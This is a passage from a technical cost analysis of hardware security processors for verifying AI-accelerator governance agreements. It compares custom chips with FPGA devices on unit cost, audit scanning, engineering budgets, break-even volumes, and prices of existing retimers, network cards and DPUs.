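| Network link (5 nm) | 2,628 | $8 | $10 | $6 | $35 | $14–$150 |
| Scale-up, one chip (5 nm) | 169 | $124 | $80 | $20 | $330 | $120–$3,200 |

Packaging has the largest effect on the price of the chips for the host and network links. Tripling the packaging allowance adds about $29, while doubling the area of the PCIe 6.0 chip adds $11, so the missing block areas matter little for these chips. Even if the supplier earned Nvidia's gross margin of 74.8%, each would cost less than $100.

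Die area affects the scale-up price most. Doubling it adds about $340, because fewer dies fit on the wafer and more of them have defects. The top of the range, $3,200, is for a very large die on a process with many defects. A designer in that position would split the die into smaller chips, and using four lowers the high case to about $1,500. In the middle case, four chips cost about the same as one, because the cost of the extra packages cancels the saving on silicon.

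### The device around the chip

The chip still needs a board, power regulators, connectors and assembly. These cost $1,315 for the PCIe 6.0 device and $1,615 for the network device, based on the allowances for the FPGA version without the FPGA or the converter chips. Adding the chip brings the totals to about $1,350 and $1,650, before the device supplier's margin. The range for the network device is roughly $750 to $4,200.

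Replacing the FPGA cuts the parts cost of a network device by more than 80%. The custom chip then accounts for 2% of what remains, so a cheaper chip would barely reduce the total. Larger savings would have to come from the card, for instance from mounting the security processor on a board that the server already has. Some of the allowances may also be too high, since they cover power regulators for an FPGA that draws about 100 watts.

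The network device adds 1.1% to the all-in cost of a Rubin accelerator for one port, or 2.2% for both. The FPGA version adds about 13% for both ports.

For the scale-up case, the chip and the network device's supporting parts together cost about $1,900. This is a minimum, because 144 lanes need a more complex board and many more connectors. A design that Nvidia built into its own boards could avoid some of those parts. For an outside supplier, access to the links is a bigger obstacle than the price of the chip.

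### The cost of proving that the chip is honest

A public design doesn't prove that the foundry followed it, so Petrie and Aarne want auditors to scan randomly chosen chips. To see every layer, an auditor usually has to remove the layers one at a time and photograph each with an electron microscope, which destroys the chip.

The formula for catching falsified calculations also gives the number of chips to scan, where *s* is the share of chips an attacker has altered and *n* is the number scanned. If 1% are altered, 459 scans give a 99% chance of finding at least one. If 0.1% are altered, the same chance takes 4,603 scans. The size of the production run barely affects these numbers as long as it is much larger than the sample. In a run of a million chips, 1% would be 10,000 chips, enough to let a large group of accelerators operate outside the rules.

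Many alterations would be easier to find, because chips printed from the same masks share the same circuits. An attacker who changed the masks would alter every chip made from them, and a single careful scan could reveal the change. The larger samples are meant to catch an attacker who makes a separate, altered batch and mixes it in. The auditors must also pick the chips themselves, after the supplier can no longer swap them.

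We found no published price for this work, so we assume a microscope that records 10 million pixels per second and costs $1 million a year to run, including staff. Scanning 15 layers of the 50 mm² host-link chip at a resolution of 10 nanometres takes about nine days. Scanning 459 chips takes 11 years of microscope time, which costs $11 million. That adds $11 per device if spread over a million devices, about a third of the chip's price, or $110 per device if spread over 100,000, several times the chip's price.

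The 5 nm chips need a finer resolution, which I assume to be 5 nanometres. The network chip has half the area but four times as many pixels per square millimetre, so its audit costs twice as much, about $22 million. Auditing the scale-up chip would cost $240 million, or $240 per device over a million devices. Splitting it into four identical chips would reduce this to about $60 million, because auditors could learn as much from dies a quarter of the size. These estimates cover the imaging but not the work of comparing the images with the design. Some changes to the transistors' chemical make-up may not show in the images.

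Another of Petrie and Aarne's options is to buy guarantee processors from several manufacturers, run the same instructions on all of them and compare the results. With three processors, the device could use whichever result at least two of them produce. Petrie and Aarne warn that adding processors may make sabotage easier, since one compromised processor might be able to stop the accelerator. Majority voting reduces that risk, provided the circuit that counts the votes is trustworthy.

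Tripling the whole device would be wasteful, because only one chip can sit in the path of the traffic. A cheaper arrangement uses one fast chip to carry the data and three small ones to check it against the rules. A 10 mm² chip on a 28 nm process costs less than $1 in silicon and about $25 once packaged, tested and sold, so three add about $75. The small chips would depend on the fast chip to forward the real traffic and enforce their decision, so auditors would still have to scan the fast chip.

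Older processes also offer a much wider choice of foundries. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC has 85% to 95% of the world's capacity at 5 nm and below, which leaves few independent suppliers for the fast chip. The PCIe 5.0 device can use 12 nm, an older process that is easier to image, but the device can't keep up with a PCIe 6.0 link. Buyers who most distrust the manufacturer may therefore have to accept a slower link or pay for more scans.

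The records of public keys need checking too. A foundry that added its own keys to the official list could make fake devices that other guarantee processors would accept. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party monitoring production publish its own list, so that outsiders can look for differences. Comparing the lists costs almost nothing. Keeping a team of ten observers at the factory, with every party represented, adds $3 million a year at an assumed $300,000 each. That is $3 per device at a million devices a year, or $30 at 100,000.

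## Engineering cost and the volume at which a custom chip becomes cheaper

Using a custom chip instead of an FPGA cuts the parts cost of a network-link device from about $10,000 to $1,650. By the estimates below, the custom chip needs about $70 million more engineering up front, which the savings repay after roughly 8,400 devices. Rubin has two network ports per accelerator, so fewer than 60 racks would use that many. The custom chip is therefore cheaper for any agreement that covers even one large data centre, but it takes years to design and is hard to fix afterwards.

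Amounts without a named source are this report's estimates. They are based on a rate of $300,000 per person-year of engineering, the same as for the factory observers in the previous section.

### What the engineering money buys

imec's *From off-the-shelf components to custom silicon* describes a chip project as starting with a specification and moving through circuit design, verification, package design, manufacturing and qualification. imec is a Belgian research organisation that also sells these services. An FPGA project also needs a specification and circuit design, as well as firmware, a board, certification and security testing. Only the custom chip needs its own layout, masks and test wafers, plus licences for the high-speed lanes and PCIe blocks that an FPGA already contains.

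Most companies license those blocks instead of designing them. AnySilicon, a trade website about chip development, lists SerDes, other interface blocks, memories and security blocks among the main licensing costs. Suppliers rarely publish prices, so the budget below allows $6 million at 12 nm, $10 million at 7 nm and $15 million at 5 nm, including design software. Licensing also conflicts with the aim of a fully public design, because suppliers usually keep their circuits secret. Cankaya and colleagues list malicious licensed circuits among the supply-chain attacks that nobody can patch after deployment.

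Verification means checking, mostly in simulation, that the circuits do what the specification requires. SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side Of The Semiconductor Design Renaissance* calls verification and validation the largest individual cost of a chip, and AnySilicon thinks first-time teams underestimate it more often than any other cost. An FPGA team can be less thorough, since correcting a missed error usually takes a new configuration file instead of a newly manufactured chip.

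SemiAnalysis put the price of a mask set in 2022 at over $1 million for 28 nm and over $10 million for 7 nm, rising towards $40 million for 3 nm. The number of masks depends on the process, so a 25 mm² security processor needs about as many as an 800 mm² accelerator die. The budget uses $3 million for 12 nm, $10 million for 7 nm and $20 million for 5 nm.

Before buying a full mask set, a designer can test parts of the chip on a shared wafer, where several customers split the cost of the masks. Europractice, a European service that books such runs, says in *Prototyping & Fabrication Services* that this cuts the cost of a prototype run to 10% or even 5%. The saving is smaller for large chips because customers pay by area. Europractice charges €27,500 per square millimetre for GlobalFoundries' 12 nm process in 2026, so prototyping the whole 50 mm² host-link chip would cost about €1.4 million,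 almost half as much as the assumed mask set. A 4 mm² test chip with only the riskiest circuits would cost €110,000. Europractice gives no public price for TSMC's 7 nm runs and lists no 5 nm runs.

Certification costs much less. NIST, the US standards agency, reviews cryptographic hardware under its current standard, FIPS 140-3. NIST (2026) charges $17,500 for a review at Level 3 and $19,000 at Level 4, plus $5,500 to validate the source of random numbers. Laboratories and consultants cost far more than these fees. ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* estimates that the full process costs $200,000 or more and takes 18 to 30 months, and that the separate validation of quantum-resistant algorithms costs another $100,000 or more.

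The wait for a certificate is harder to predict. ABI Research reports a queue of nearly two years, but Lawlor (2025), in a talk for the testing laboratory Lightship Security, reported plans to shorten it to six months by the end of 2025 and clear it by mid-2026. Certificates are still being issued, and atsec's *Cryptographic Testing* lists one for a hardware module in Nvidia's Vera, dated 23 November 2026. An FPGA builder may have a small advantage, because NIST's *IUT List* (2026) shows AMD's Versal among the modules under test. A certificate for AMD's chip wouldn't cover a security processor built on it, but it could reduce the remaining testing.

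Recertifying frequent updates could cause more trouble than getting the first certificate. flexHEG's quarterly updates would cost only $22,000 a year in NIST fees, at $5,500 each, but if a review takes longer than three months, the next version will be due before NIST has approved the previous one.

Outside specialists should also attack the device before anyone relies on it, and server makers will want to test it with their own boards, firmware and cooling. Neither job has a standard price, and the budget allows $2 million for each.

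### Why the usual totals are too high

Some published estimates of the cost of designing a single chip are much higher. Electronic Design, a trade magazine, gives $200 million for a 7 nm chip. The consultancy International Business Strategies (IBS) estimates $725 million for a 2 nm chip, as Shilov reports in *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design*. A 5 nm chip would cost somewhere between the two. If a security processor cost that much to design, the case for an ASIC would be much weaker.

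Software ($314 million) and verification ($154 million) make up 65% of the IBS total. According to Shilov, the total is for a fairly large chip developed from scratch by a company with no earlier designs, using traditional methods rather than AI-based design tools. In practice, start-ups license whatever they can, and established companies reuse their own circuits and code. A security processor is also small, and most of its area is lanes and other blocks that its designer can license.

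Synopsys (2026), which sells chip-design software and licensed blocks, puts the design cost of an advanced AI chip at $500 million to $875 million. It adds that a typical design needs two or three tape-outs (releases of a finished design to the factory), for a total of $1 billion to $2.5 billion before the first chip ships. That total is roughly the whole design cost multiplied by two or three. But a second tape-out repeats some masks, wafers and tests, and very little of the architecture or software work, so the total probably counts a lot of work more than once. Synopsys takes its design costs from IBS, so its figures don't independently support the $725 million.

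Reported costs for smaller projects are much lower. SemiAnalysis worked with several start-ups that made 7 nm chips for $50 million to $75 million each, including software, design and tape-out. *imec on the Benefits of ASICs and How to Seize Them* (Nenni, 2025) summarises an imec white paper that puts a high-performance 7 nm design at about $40 million. imec wants customers to believe that custom chips are affordable, while Synopsys benefits if start-ups think they need help. SemiAnalysis' range comes from real projects and is the best guide of the three, although it dates from 2022.

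### What the proposed research budgets cover

Petrie and Aarne divide the development of flexHEG into four projects and estimate the labour for each. The table converts their person-years to dollars.

| Work | Person-years | Cost at $300,000 each |
|---|---:|---:|
| Adapting a tamper-evident enclosure | 2–10 | $0.6–3.0 million |
| Assessing existing network cards and processors | 2–4 | $0.6–1.2 million |
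| Designing the guarantee processor | 10–40 | $3.0–12.0 million |
| Recording and checking what the accelerator computes | 24 | $7.2 million |
| Checking those records against rules | 14 or more | $4.2 million or more |
| **Total** | **52–92 or more** | **$15.6–27.6 million or more** |

The low end of their $10 million to $100 million range would pay for the smallest version of this plan only if a person-year cost less than about $190,000. The high end would leave more than $70 million for making chips, attacking them to test their security, and fitting them to real servers. They envision the processor as a reusable block for someone else's network card or accelerator, and the 10 to 40 person-years for that block would not cover a complete 800-gigabit chip with its own lanes and masks.

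If all of it went on labour, IFP's $30 million would employ about 33 people for three years, or 100 person-years. That is slightly more than the largest total in the table. The two budgets are not independent, because the IFP essay's author also worked on the flexHEG reports. IFP leaves energy use, performance and maintenance until after the prototype.

Cankaya and colleagues propose a much smaller project, a Secure Gateway Device for the edge of a data centre. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. Five engineers for four months would cost $500,000. The demonstration could use one AI server, one FPGA device and one verification server. It would not show whether a per-accelerator device can keep up with its link. Cankaya and colleagues' software simulation ran at about 39 megabits per second, 20,000 times slower than an 800-gigabit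 port, although they cite earlier hardware that did parts of the job at 100 gigabits per second.

### The engineering bill for each version

The next table shows the estimated full cost of a product that server makers could install. The estimate assumes 25 person-years of circuit design and 10 of verification for the FPGA version, and 50 of each for a custom chip. For firmware and rule checks, it uses the 38 person-years in Petrie and Aarne's last two projects.

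| Cost in $ million | FPGA version | Host-link chip, PCIe 5.0 (12 nm) | Host-link chip, PCIe 6.0 (7 nm) | Network-link chip (5 nm) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| *Same for every version* | | | | |
| Assessing existing parts | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Firmware and rule checks | 11.4 | 11.4 | 11.4 | 11.4 |
| Board design | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| FIPS certification | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Outside security testing | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
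| Qualification by server makers | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| *Larger for a custom chip* | | | | |
| Circuit design | 7.5 | 15.0 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| Verification | 3.0 | 15.0 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| Licensed blocks and design software | 1.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |
| *Custom chip only* | | | | |
| Test runs | – | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| First mask set | – | 3.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| One revision | – | 1.5 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
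| Package design and factory tests | – | 3.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| **Total** | **29.6** | **63.1** | **78.1** | **100.1** |

The 7 nm total is just above the $50 million to $75 million that the start-ups cited by SemiAnalysis spent at that node. The difference is expected, because the total also includes certification and the work with server makers. The revision allowance is half the price of a mask set, since a correction usually changes only some of the masks.

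### The break-even volume

Each version costs its engineering budget *N* plus its unit cost *u* for every device. The two totals are equal at the volume *V*:

> V = (N_ASIC − N_FPGA) ÷ (u_FPGA − u_ASIC)

If, using invented round numbers, the custom chip costs $60 million to engineer and $200 per device, and the FPGA version costs $10 million to engineer and $4,000 per device, then *V* is about 13,000. The custom chip is cheaper in total only above that volume.

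For the network link, the custom chip costs an estimated $70.5 million more to engineer than the FPGA version but saves $8,365 in parts per device, so *V* is about 8,400. The host-link chips break even sooner, at about 6,100 devices for the 7 nm chip and 4,200 for the 12 nm one, because their masks and licences cost less. The scale-up links have no useful break-even volume, because an FPGA version would need several of the largest chips for each accelerator.

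Costs that are the same for both versions don't affect *V*. For example, if firmware cost twice as much as expected, both versions would be more expensive but *V* would stay the same. The unit costs here leave out the device supplier's margin. Adding the same percentage margin to both would widen the gap between them and lower *V*.

The table changes one or more inputs for the network-link device.

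| Change | Break-even volume |
|---|---:|
| None | 8,400 |
| FPGA costs $12,000 instead of $8,000 | 5,700 |
| FPGA costs $4,000 | 16,200 |
| Custom chip costs $150 instead of $35 | 8,500 |
| Chip needs a second revision | 9,600 |
| Auditors scan 459 custom chips, at $22 million | 11,100 |
| $4,000 FPGA, second revision and scans together | 23,500 |
| Custom version costs $500 million to engineer | 56,000 |
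| Custom version costs $2.5 billion to engineer | 295,000 |

The volume at which a custom chip becomes cheaper depends most on the price of the FPGA and hardly at all on the custom chip's own price. Counting the cost of scans only for the custom chip biases the comparison against it, because a state that distrusts the foundry would probably want to scan some FPGAs too.

imec's example shows how unusual these numbers are. Its 7 nm chip costs $50 to $60 and replaces a commercial processor that costs $90 to $100, which saves about $40 a unit. Recovering $40 million of engineering takes a million units, or four years at imec's 250,000 a year. The security processor needs less than 1% of that volume, because the part it replaces costs thousands of dollars.

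Volume also determines how much of the engineering bill each device carries.

| Network-link devices made | FPGA version, parts and engineering | Custom version, parts and engineering |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | $39,600 | $101,800 |
| 10,000 | $13,000 | $11,700 |
| 100,000 | $10,300 | $2,650 |
| 1,000,000 | $10,000 | $1,750 |

### How many devices would anyone buy?

Nvidia took in $20 billion from Vera Rubin in its latest quarter, the product's first on sale. That is about 185,000 accelerators at the estimated rack price of $108,000 per accelerator, or about 350,000 if Nvidia received only Morgan Stanley's prices for the accelerator and half a Vera CPU. Both figures are many times the break-even volume.

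Nvidia probably ships millions of accelerators a year. If only half of its $115.8 billion quarterly revenue came from accelerators, all sold at Rubin's rack price, it would still sell about 2.1 million a year. At one device per accelerator, those sales would reach the break-even volume in less than two days. Even the $2.5 billion engineering bill would take under two months to recover.

A custom chip could still fail to reach 8,400 devices if no agreement is reached. AnySilicon advises start-ups against an ASIC while the architecture is still changing from week to week, and lists committed or predictable customers as one sign that an ASIC makes sense. Security processors currently have neither a settled design nor a customer. If an agreement falls through, the sponsor would lose up to $100 million on a custom chip, compared with up to $30 million on an FPGA version. But the custom chip would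 save $837 million in parts over 100,000 devices, so spending the extra $70.5 million makes sense if the chance of such an order is above about 8%.

The break-even volume fits on four wafers, and a million devices would take about 390. A foundry with full order books has little commercial reason to favour a customer with such small orders, so governments might have to ask for the capacity themselves.

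The volume could also be split among several designs, because accelerators from different companies use different scale-up links, and each link would need its own chip or at least its own lanes. The data-centre network is more standardised, so one network-link chip is more likely to work with several makers' accelerators.

### Changing links, permanent errors and long waits

Links get faster with most accelerator generations, so the custom chip would need frequent redesigns. Each new version could reuse the firmware and most of the processor design, but it would need new lanes, masks and tests. If a redesign costs $55 million, it adds $55 per device across a million devices, or $5,500 per device across 10,000. Frequent redesigns are therefore affordable under an industry-wide rule but very expensive for a small pilot.

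Petrie and Aarne give 800 gigabits per second for ConnectX-8, and its successor on Rubin runs at the same speed, so the network link on Rubin does not by itself require faster encryption. They want the guarantee processor to encrypt at 800 or 1,600 gigabits per second, or at least to have a clear way to reach those speeds. Paying for some spare speed in the first chip could postpone the need for a second.

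Errors in the silicon are a more serious risk. SemiAnalysis reports that Intel's Ice Lake server chip took six revisions to ship, and that its successor, Sapphire Rapids, had gone through twelve versions by mid-2022 and still wasn't ready for volume production. Both chips are much more complicated than a security processor. Nvidia often gets from first silicon to a finished product in less than a year, but a new team working on its first chip is unlikely to do as well.

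Custom devices may be cheaper than FPGAs even if they have to be replaced. FPGAs are usually recommended when requirements are uncertain, because firmware can't repair every error after deployment. But for the price of one FPGA device, an operator could buy a custom device and replace it five times. In a deployment of a million devices, using custom devices instead of FPGAs would save $8.4 billion, and replacing them all once would cost $1.65 billion in parts. Technicians would also have to open a million sealed enclosures with inspectors present, which would be slow, but the remaining saving could pay for a lot of labour.

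Developing a custom chip also takes time that extra spending can't recover. Europractice's *TSMC Run Schedule 2026* (2026) lists a 7 nm test run that goes to the factory on 7 April and ships around 6 August, with a reservation deadline the previous December. If design and verification take 18 months, manufacturing four, testing three and one revision six, a project that started in December 2026 would have chips in mid-2029. An operator who knew about a flaw in the chip could exploit it until a corrected version arrived, whereas the owner of an FPGA device might fix a flaw within days.

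Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG ready for large-scale deployment by 2027. They thought a third-party project could deploy it within two to four years if it could be integrated easily by updating firmware or adding parts to existing servers. A new custom chip would miss the 2027 target by years, and its designers would have to guess which links accelerators will use in 2029.

### Between an FPGA and a full custom chip

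A structured ASIC is a partly finished chip. The manufacturer makes the lower layers in advance for all its customers, and each customer designs only some of the wiring layers above. If a quarter of the masks were new, a 7 nm design would need about $2.5 million of masks instead of $10 million, and revisions would also be cheaper. This would lower the break-even volume by at most about 1,400 devices, because the finished chips usually cost more than full custom ones. The buyer also has to accept whatever lanes the manufacturer includes. Since the break-even volume is already in the thousands, a structured ASIC offers little beyond a shorter wait.

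A designer could also buy the difficult part, the 200-gigabit lanes, as a chiplet (a small die combined with others in one package) and put the security processor's own circuits on an older, cheaper process. Tom's Hardware's *New semiconductor firm breaks cover backed by $43 million in early-stage funding* describes TYLsemi, a start-up that plans to sell standard chiplets for connections and power delivery. Buying the chiplet would avoid the 5 nm masks and the SerDes licence, but the designer would have to trust a bought part that carries all the traffic. Cankaya and colleagues cite the substitution of a die inside the package as a known form of attack.

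A custom chip can include a block of FPGA circuits for the parts of the design most likely to change. Petrie and Aarne list FPGA capability as one option for the guarantee processor, alongside or instead of a general-purpose processor. Adding a 20 mm² block to the network-link chip would raise the chip's price by about $10, plus a licence. The block could hold new rules, a new way of reading headers or a replacement for a faulty hash circuit. It probably couldn't take over all the encryption at full speed, and it couldn't repair a bad lane. Even so, $10 is a small price for the ability to fix some errors without replacing the device.

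The FPGA version can also come first, with the custom chip following later. MIPS's *Accelerating Chip Prototype to Product* (2026) describes Apex Compute, a start-up that went from its first funding to a working FPGA development kit in under ten months and was aiming to tape out an ASIC by the end of 2026. MIPS is promoting its own services, and Apex makes small AI accelerators, but the same order would suit a security processor because engineers could test the rules on real traffic before fixing anything in silicon. imec advises designers to plan for the later ASIC while building the first prototype. For a security processor, that would mean keeping its circuits separate from AMD's fixed Ethernet and encryption blocks, which the custom chip would have to replace with licensed ones.

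The FPGA stage saves money only if it stays small. A pilot of 1,000 FPGA devices costs $8.4 million more in parts than the same number of custom devices. That is less than the allowance for one revision of the 5 nm chip, so finding a single serious error during the pilot could save more than the pilot's extra cost. At 10,000 devices the extra cost is $84 million, more than the custom chip's entire additional engineering budget, and a sponsor would need a pressing reason not to wait for the custom chip.

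## Prices of retimers, network cards and DPUs as a check

Most of the $1,650 parts cost of the custom network device is for its board, memory, power regulators and assembly, and these are estimates that no supplier has confirmed. One check is the price of existing hardware that carries the same links. Nvidia's 800-gigabit network card sells for $2,080 to $2,841. The custom device would sell for about $2,460 if its supplier kept 30% of the hardware price and spread the engineering cost over a million units. That is within the Nvidia card's price range, so the estimate looks reasonable. The FPGA version looks expensive by comparison, because its parts alone cost about $10,000.

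Amounts without a named source are again own estimates.

### Products and prices

The card prices come from resellers. Saitech lists Nvidia's ConnectX-8 at $2,080, marked down from $2,768 (*NVIDIA 900-9X81E-00EX-ST0 ConnectX-8 C8180 HHHL SuperNIC 800Gbs Host Bus Adapter*). CCNY Tech lists it at $2,841 (*NVIDIA ConnectX-8 SuperNIC C8180 Infiniband/Ethernet Host Bus Adapter*), and the Latvian shop aio.lv lists the same card at €2,314 before tax. One version of Nvidia's BlueField-3 DPU, the B3220, is listed at €3,665 for one and €3,446 each for ten or more (*GPU-NVDPU-BA3220 NVIDIA B3220 DPU / SmartNIC*).

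Searches found no unit price for retimers from Astera Labs, Broadcom, Marvell or Credo. They also found none for AMD's Pensando DPUs, for FPGA network cards from Napatech, BittWare or Cisco, or for server management modules.

The specifications in the table come mainly from Nvidia's manuals for the ConnectX-8 and ConnectX-9, its BlueField-4 data sheet, Express Computer Systems' *NVIDIA BlueField-3 2x 200GbE B3220 DPU*, and Cisco's V9P data sheet (2021). Cankaya describes the Napatech cards and the Credo retimer. InfiniBand is an alternative to Ethernet that many AI clusters use.

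| Product | What it does to traffic | Speed | Power | Size | Price for one, and source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCIe 5 or 6 retimer (such as Astera's Aries) | Cleans and repeats the signal | 32 or 64 Gb/s per lane | Not found | One chip | Not found |
| 224 Gb/s retimer (Credo Blue Heron) | Cleans and repeats the signal | 224 Gb/s per lane | Not found | One chip | Not found |
| ConnectX-8 network card | Sends, receives and encrypts | 800 Gb/s InfiniBand, 400 Gb/s Ethernet | Not public | 69 × 168 mm | $2,080–$2,841, resellers |
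| ConnectX-9 network card | Sends, receives and encrypts | 800 Gb/s on either | Not found | 69 × 168 mm | Not found |
| BlueField-3 DPU (B3220) | Encrypts, filters, runs software on it | Two 200 Gb/s ports | 150 W | Full height, half length | €3,665, reseller |
| BlueField-4 DPU | Encrypts, filters, runs software on it | 800 Gb/s | Not found | Card or server module | Not found |
| Cisco V9P FPGA card | Whatever its owner programs | Two 200 Gb/s ports | Extra supply needed above 75 W | 69 × 168 mm | Not found |
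| Napatech FPGA card | Captures and timestamps | Up to two 200 Gb/s ports | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| DC-SCM management module | Nothing; it manages the server | Off the main data path | Not found | Small plug-in module | Not found |

### Retimers set a floor

Signals at PCIe 5 and 6 speeds fade quickly in circuit boards and copper cables, and retimers restore them. SemiAnalysis notes that AI servers can have retimers on both the accelerators' board and the CPUs' board, and that the number per accelerator depends on the operator's design.

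A 16-lane retimer recovers the bits from a signal and resends them, using 32 SerDes lanes. An in-line security processor on the host link needs as many lanes to do the same, and it also reads packets, checks rules and holds keys for signed reports, so the price of a retimer is a floor for the price of the security processor's chip.

Company accounts give a rough idea of that floor. Astera Labs reported revenue of $852.5 million for 2025, or about $170 per accelerator, assuming the world bought five million accelerators that year. Its retimer sales per accelerator were lower, because the total includes other products and retimers for ordinary servers, but total spending on retimers also includes rival suppliers' sales. Retimers therefore probably cost between tens of dollars and about $200 per accelerator.

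The method used earlier for custom chips gives a compatible figure. A retimer with only the host-link processor's PCIe 6.0 lanes and some wiring would have an area of about 20 mm² on a 7 nm process and cost about $20 to make. Astera's gross margin is 75.7%, according to a summary of its annual report (Market Inference, 2026). At that margin, the retimer would sell for about $83, so $170 would buy two. The full host-link chip, which adds link controllers, encryption, memory and small processors, would sell for about $95, also at that margin, instead of the $33 estimated with a 30% margin.

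This is a weak check because it relies on assumed lane areas and an assumed accelerator count. Still, the $12 difference between the two chips suggests that if a retimer maker added the security functions to its own chip, the extra silicon would cost very little. Most of the added expense would be in design and verification.

The price of a retimer, like that of the custom security processor, also depends on the hardware around it. According to MarketBeat's account of an Astera earnings call, the average selling price of retimers is rising because more of them are used in cables.

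A retimer could also become a tap for copper links. Cankaya explains that a retimer already turns the electrical signal into a clean stream of bits inside the chip, but standard parts have no output for a copy, so the manufacturer would have to add one. At 224 gigabits per second per lane, the chip must compensate for up to 45 decibels of signal loss, a loss that leaves about one part in 30,000 of the original power. Credo's chip for this speed was due to enter production in the third quarter of 2026. Cankaya expects any method of tapping copper to take at least a year before manufacturing can start.

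### Network cards cover most of the hardware

The ConnectX-8 has much of what the network-link device needs. It has four 200-gigabit-per-second network lanes, a 16-lane PCIe 6.0 connection, encryption, and secure boot, which stops the card from running firmware without an approved signature. *ConnectX-8 SuperNIC* (Burstein, 2025) describes dedicated circuits for RDMA. It also describes "deep data-path programmability", which means some of the processing can be changed after manufacture.

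Outsiders have no way to trust the card, because Nvidia keeps the design secret and decides which firmware the card accepts. The card also has no built-in rules about AI workloads, no storage for months of logs, and no circuits for repeating the accelerator's arithmetic.

The ConnectX-8's $2,080 price allows a closer test of the parts estimate. The $1,650 for the custom device includes $250 of memory and $400 of connectors, cables and optics, most of which a bare network card doesn't have. The remaining parts cost $1,000. If the ConnectX-8 also cost $1,000 to make, Nvidia and the reseller would together keep 52% of its price. If they kept 74.8%, which is Nvidia's company-wide gross margin, the card would cost only $520 to make.

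The allowances for the board, power and assembly are therefore between about right and twice as high as they should be. Nvidia's margin on network cards could show where in that range they fall, but the company doesn't publish it. Halving them would cut the custom device's parts cost from $1,650 to about $1,170 and its selling price from $2,460 to about $1,770. Large buyers presumably pay less than resellers' prices for the ConnectX-8, which also suggests a lower cost.

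Wing reports recent purchase orders for Blackwell Ultra racks at just under $5 million each, or about $69,000 per accelerator. These racks have one ConnectX-8 network card per accelerator, which at $2,080 makes up 3% of that price. Buyers therefore already accept a higher share for a network card than Petrie and Aarne's typical limit of 1–2% for a security processor, although the network card also makes the accelerators more useful.

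### DPUs come closest to the finished device

A DPU is a network card with its own processors and memory. Nvidia says BlueField-3 also contains a management controller, which lets an administrator control the device and protect its firmware over a separate network. BlueField-3 could therefore run rule-checking software without relying on the server's CPU. It costs €3,665, more than the custom device, although it handles only 400 gigabits per second. Part of the extra cost is for general-purpose computing that a security processor may not need.

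BlueField-4 is twice as fast as its predecessor. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA BlueField-4 DPU at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) describes 64 Arm processor cores and a ConnectX-9 network chip that encrypts traffic as it passes. Chu and colleagues explain that Nvidia reuses its large Grace CPU for the processor, with 128 gigabytes of memory and 512 gigabytes of removable storage. Pricing the network chip like a ConnectX-8, the CPU like the newer Vera, at $5,000, and the memory at $15 per gigabyte gives a total of about $9,000. This is probably too high, because Grace is an older CPU and BlueField-4 uses only some of its cores.

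Nvidia's Astra system lets one BlueField-4 manage all the ConnectX-9 cards in a tray of four Rubin accelerators. According to ServeTheHome, Astra enforces access rules and collects traffic measurements at line rate without involving the server's CPU. The tray has 7.2 terabits per second of network bandwidth, including 1.6 for each accelerator. Nvidia says giving each network card its own CPU and memory would use four times as much power. Astra is the closest product on sale to a security processor for all of a tray's network links.

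However, Nvidia designed Astra to protect a cloud company from its customers, so the cloud company administers the DPU. In an AI agreement, the cloud company may be the one under inspection. The same hardware could also be used for inspection, but outsiders would need to control the rules and signing keys, and they would still have to trust Nvidia's closed design. A DPU on the network also misses traffic that stays on NVLink inside the rack.

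Chu and colleagues expect only CoreWeave and some smaller cloud companies to use Nvidia's BlueField-4 DPU, although Nvidia presents it as part of every Vera Rubin system. They expect most of the largest operators to replace it with their own module or a plain ConnectX-9, which is cheaper.

Amazon's Nitro is the best-known security card built by an operator for its own use. Petrie and Aarne explain that Amazon moves security-sensitive work onto Nitro cards to keep customers' virtual machines apart. Amazon doesn't sell the cards, so they have no market price, but Nitro shows that a large operator will pay for a custom security card when it controls the design and benefits from the protection. A rival government would have no more reason to trust Nitro than BlueField, because Amazon holds the keys.

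### FPGA cards and management modules

FPGA network cards give their owner the most control over the checks. Napatech's can capture all the traffic from two 200-gigabit ports and timestamp it to the nanosecond, according to Cankaya. LDA's NeoTap X, a slower device for 100-gigabit links, has 60 terabytes of storage for financial records. That would hold nearly two years of logs for one accelerator at the earlier estimate of 7.8 terabytes every three months.

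Cisco's V9P shows why existing cards are too slow for a modern AI network. Its FPGA has 32 transceivers that each run at about 33 gigabits per second, half connected to the network ports and half to PCIe. If the card were used in-line, one 200-gigabit port would face the accelerator and the other the network. Matching the bandwidth of one 800-gigabit port would therefore take four cards, plus other hardware to split the traffic between them. When Cisco published the data sheet, only eight of the V9P's 16 PCIe lanes were in use, and those ran at PCIe 3 speed.

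At a 30% margin, the FPGA version would sell for about $14,300. That is somewhat more than AMD charges for its VP1202 evaluation board, and at least five times the price of a ConnectX-8.

The last class, the DC-SCM (Datacenter Secure Control Module), is a standard plug-in module for managing and securing a server. Petrie and Aarne like it because operators can replace it without replacing the motherboard, and because it affects the accelerator's performance less than a network card does. It can already read data such as the board's power use, and it might be able to read accelerator memory over PCIe. Nvidia's NVL72 uses the standard's electrical connections in a module that is 10% smaller. But because the DC-SCM isn't on the main data path, it can't inspect or encrypt network traffic, and an operator could more easily feed it false readings.

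### Would a new device sell at these prices?

A sceptic could object that ConnectX cards are cheap because Nvidia makes millions of them and has competitors, whereas a security processor would be made in smaller numbers and have no competitors.

The objection about volume applies to pilots but not to a general requirement. If Nvidia sells about 2.1 million accelerators a year with two network cards each, it needs 4.2 million cards a year. An agreement that required a security processor on every port would create demand for just as many processors. If only 10,000 devices were made, engineering would cost $10,000 per device, and each would sell for about $12,400, five times the price if a million were made.

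The comparison products already carry high margins, which weakens the objection about competition. Astera kept 75.7% of its revenue after production costs, and Nvidia's margin is almost the same. On the call that MarketBeat describes, Astera said its PCIe 6 retimer was the only one of its type shipping in high volume. Prices would probably be lower in a competitive market.

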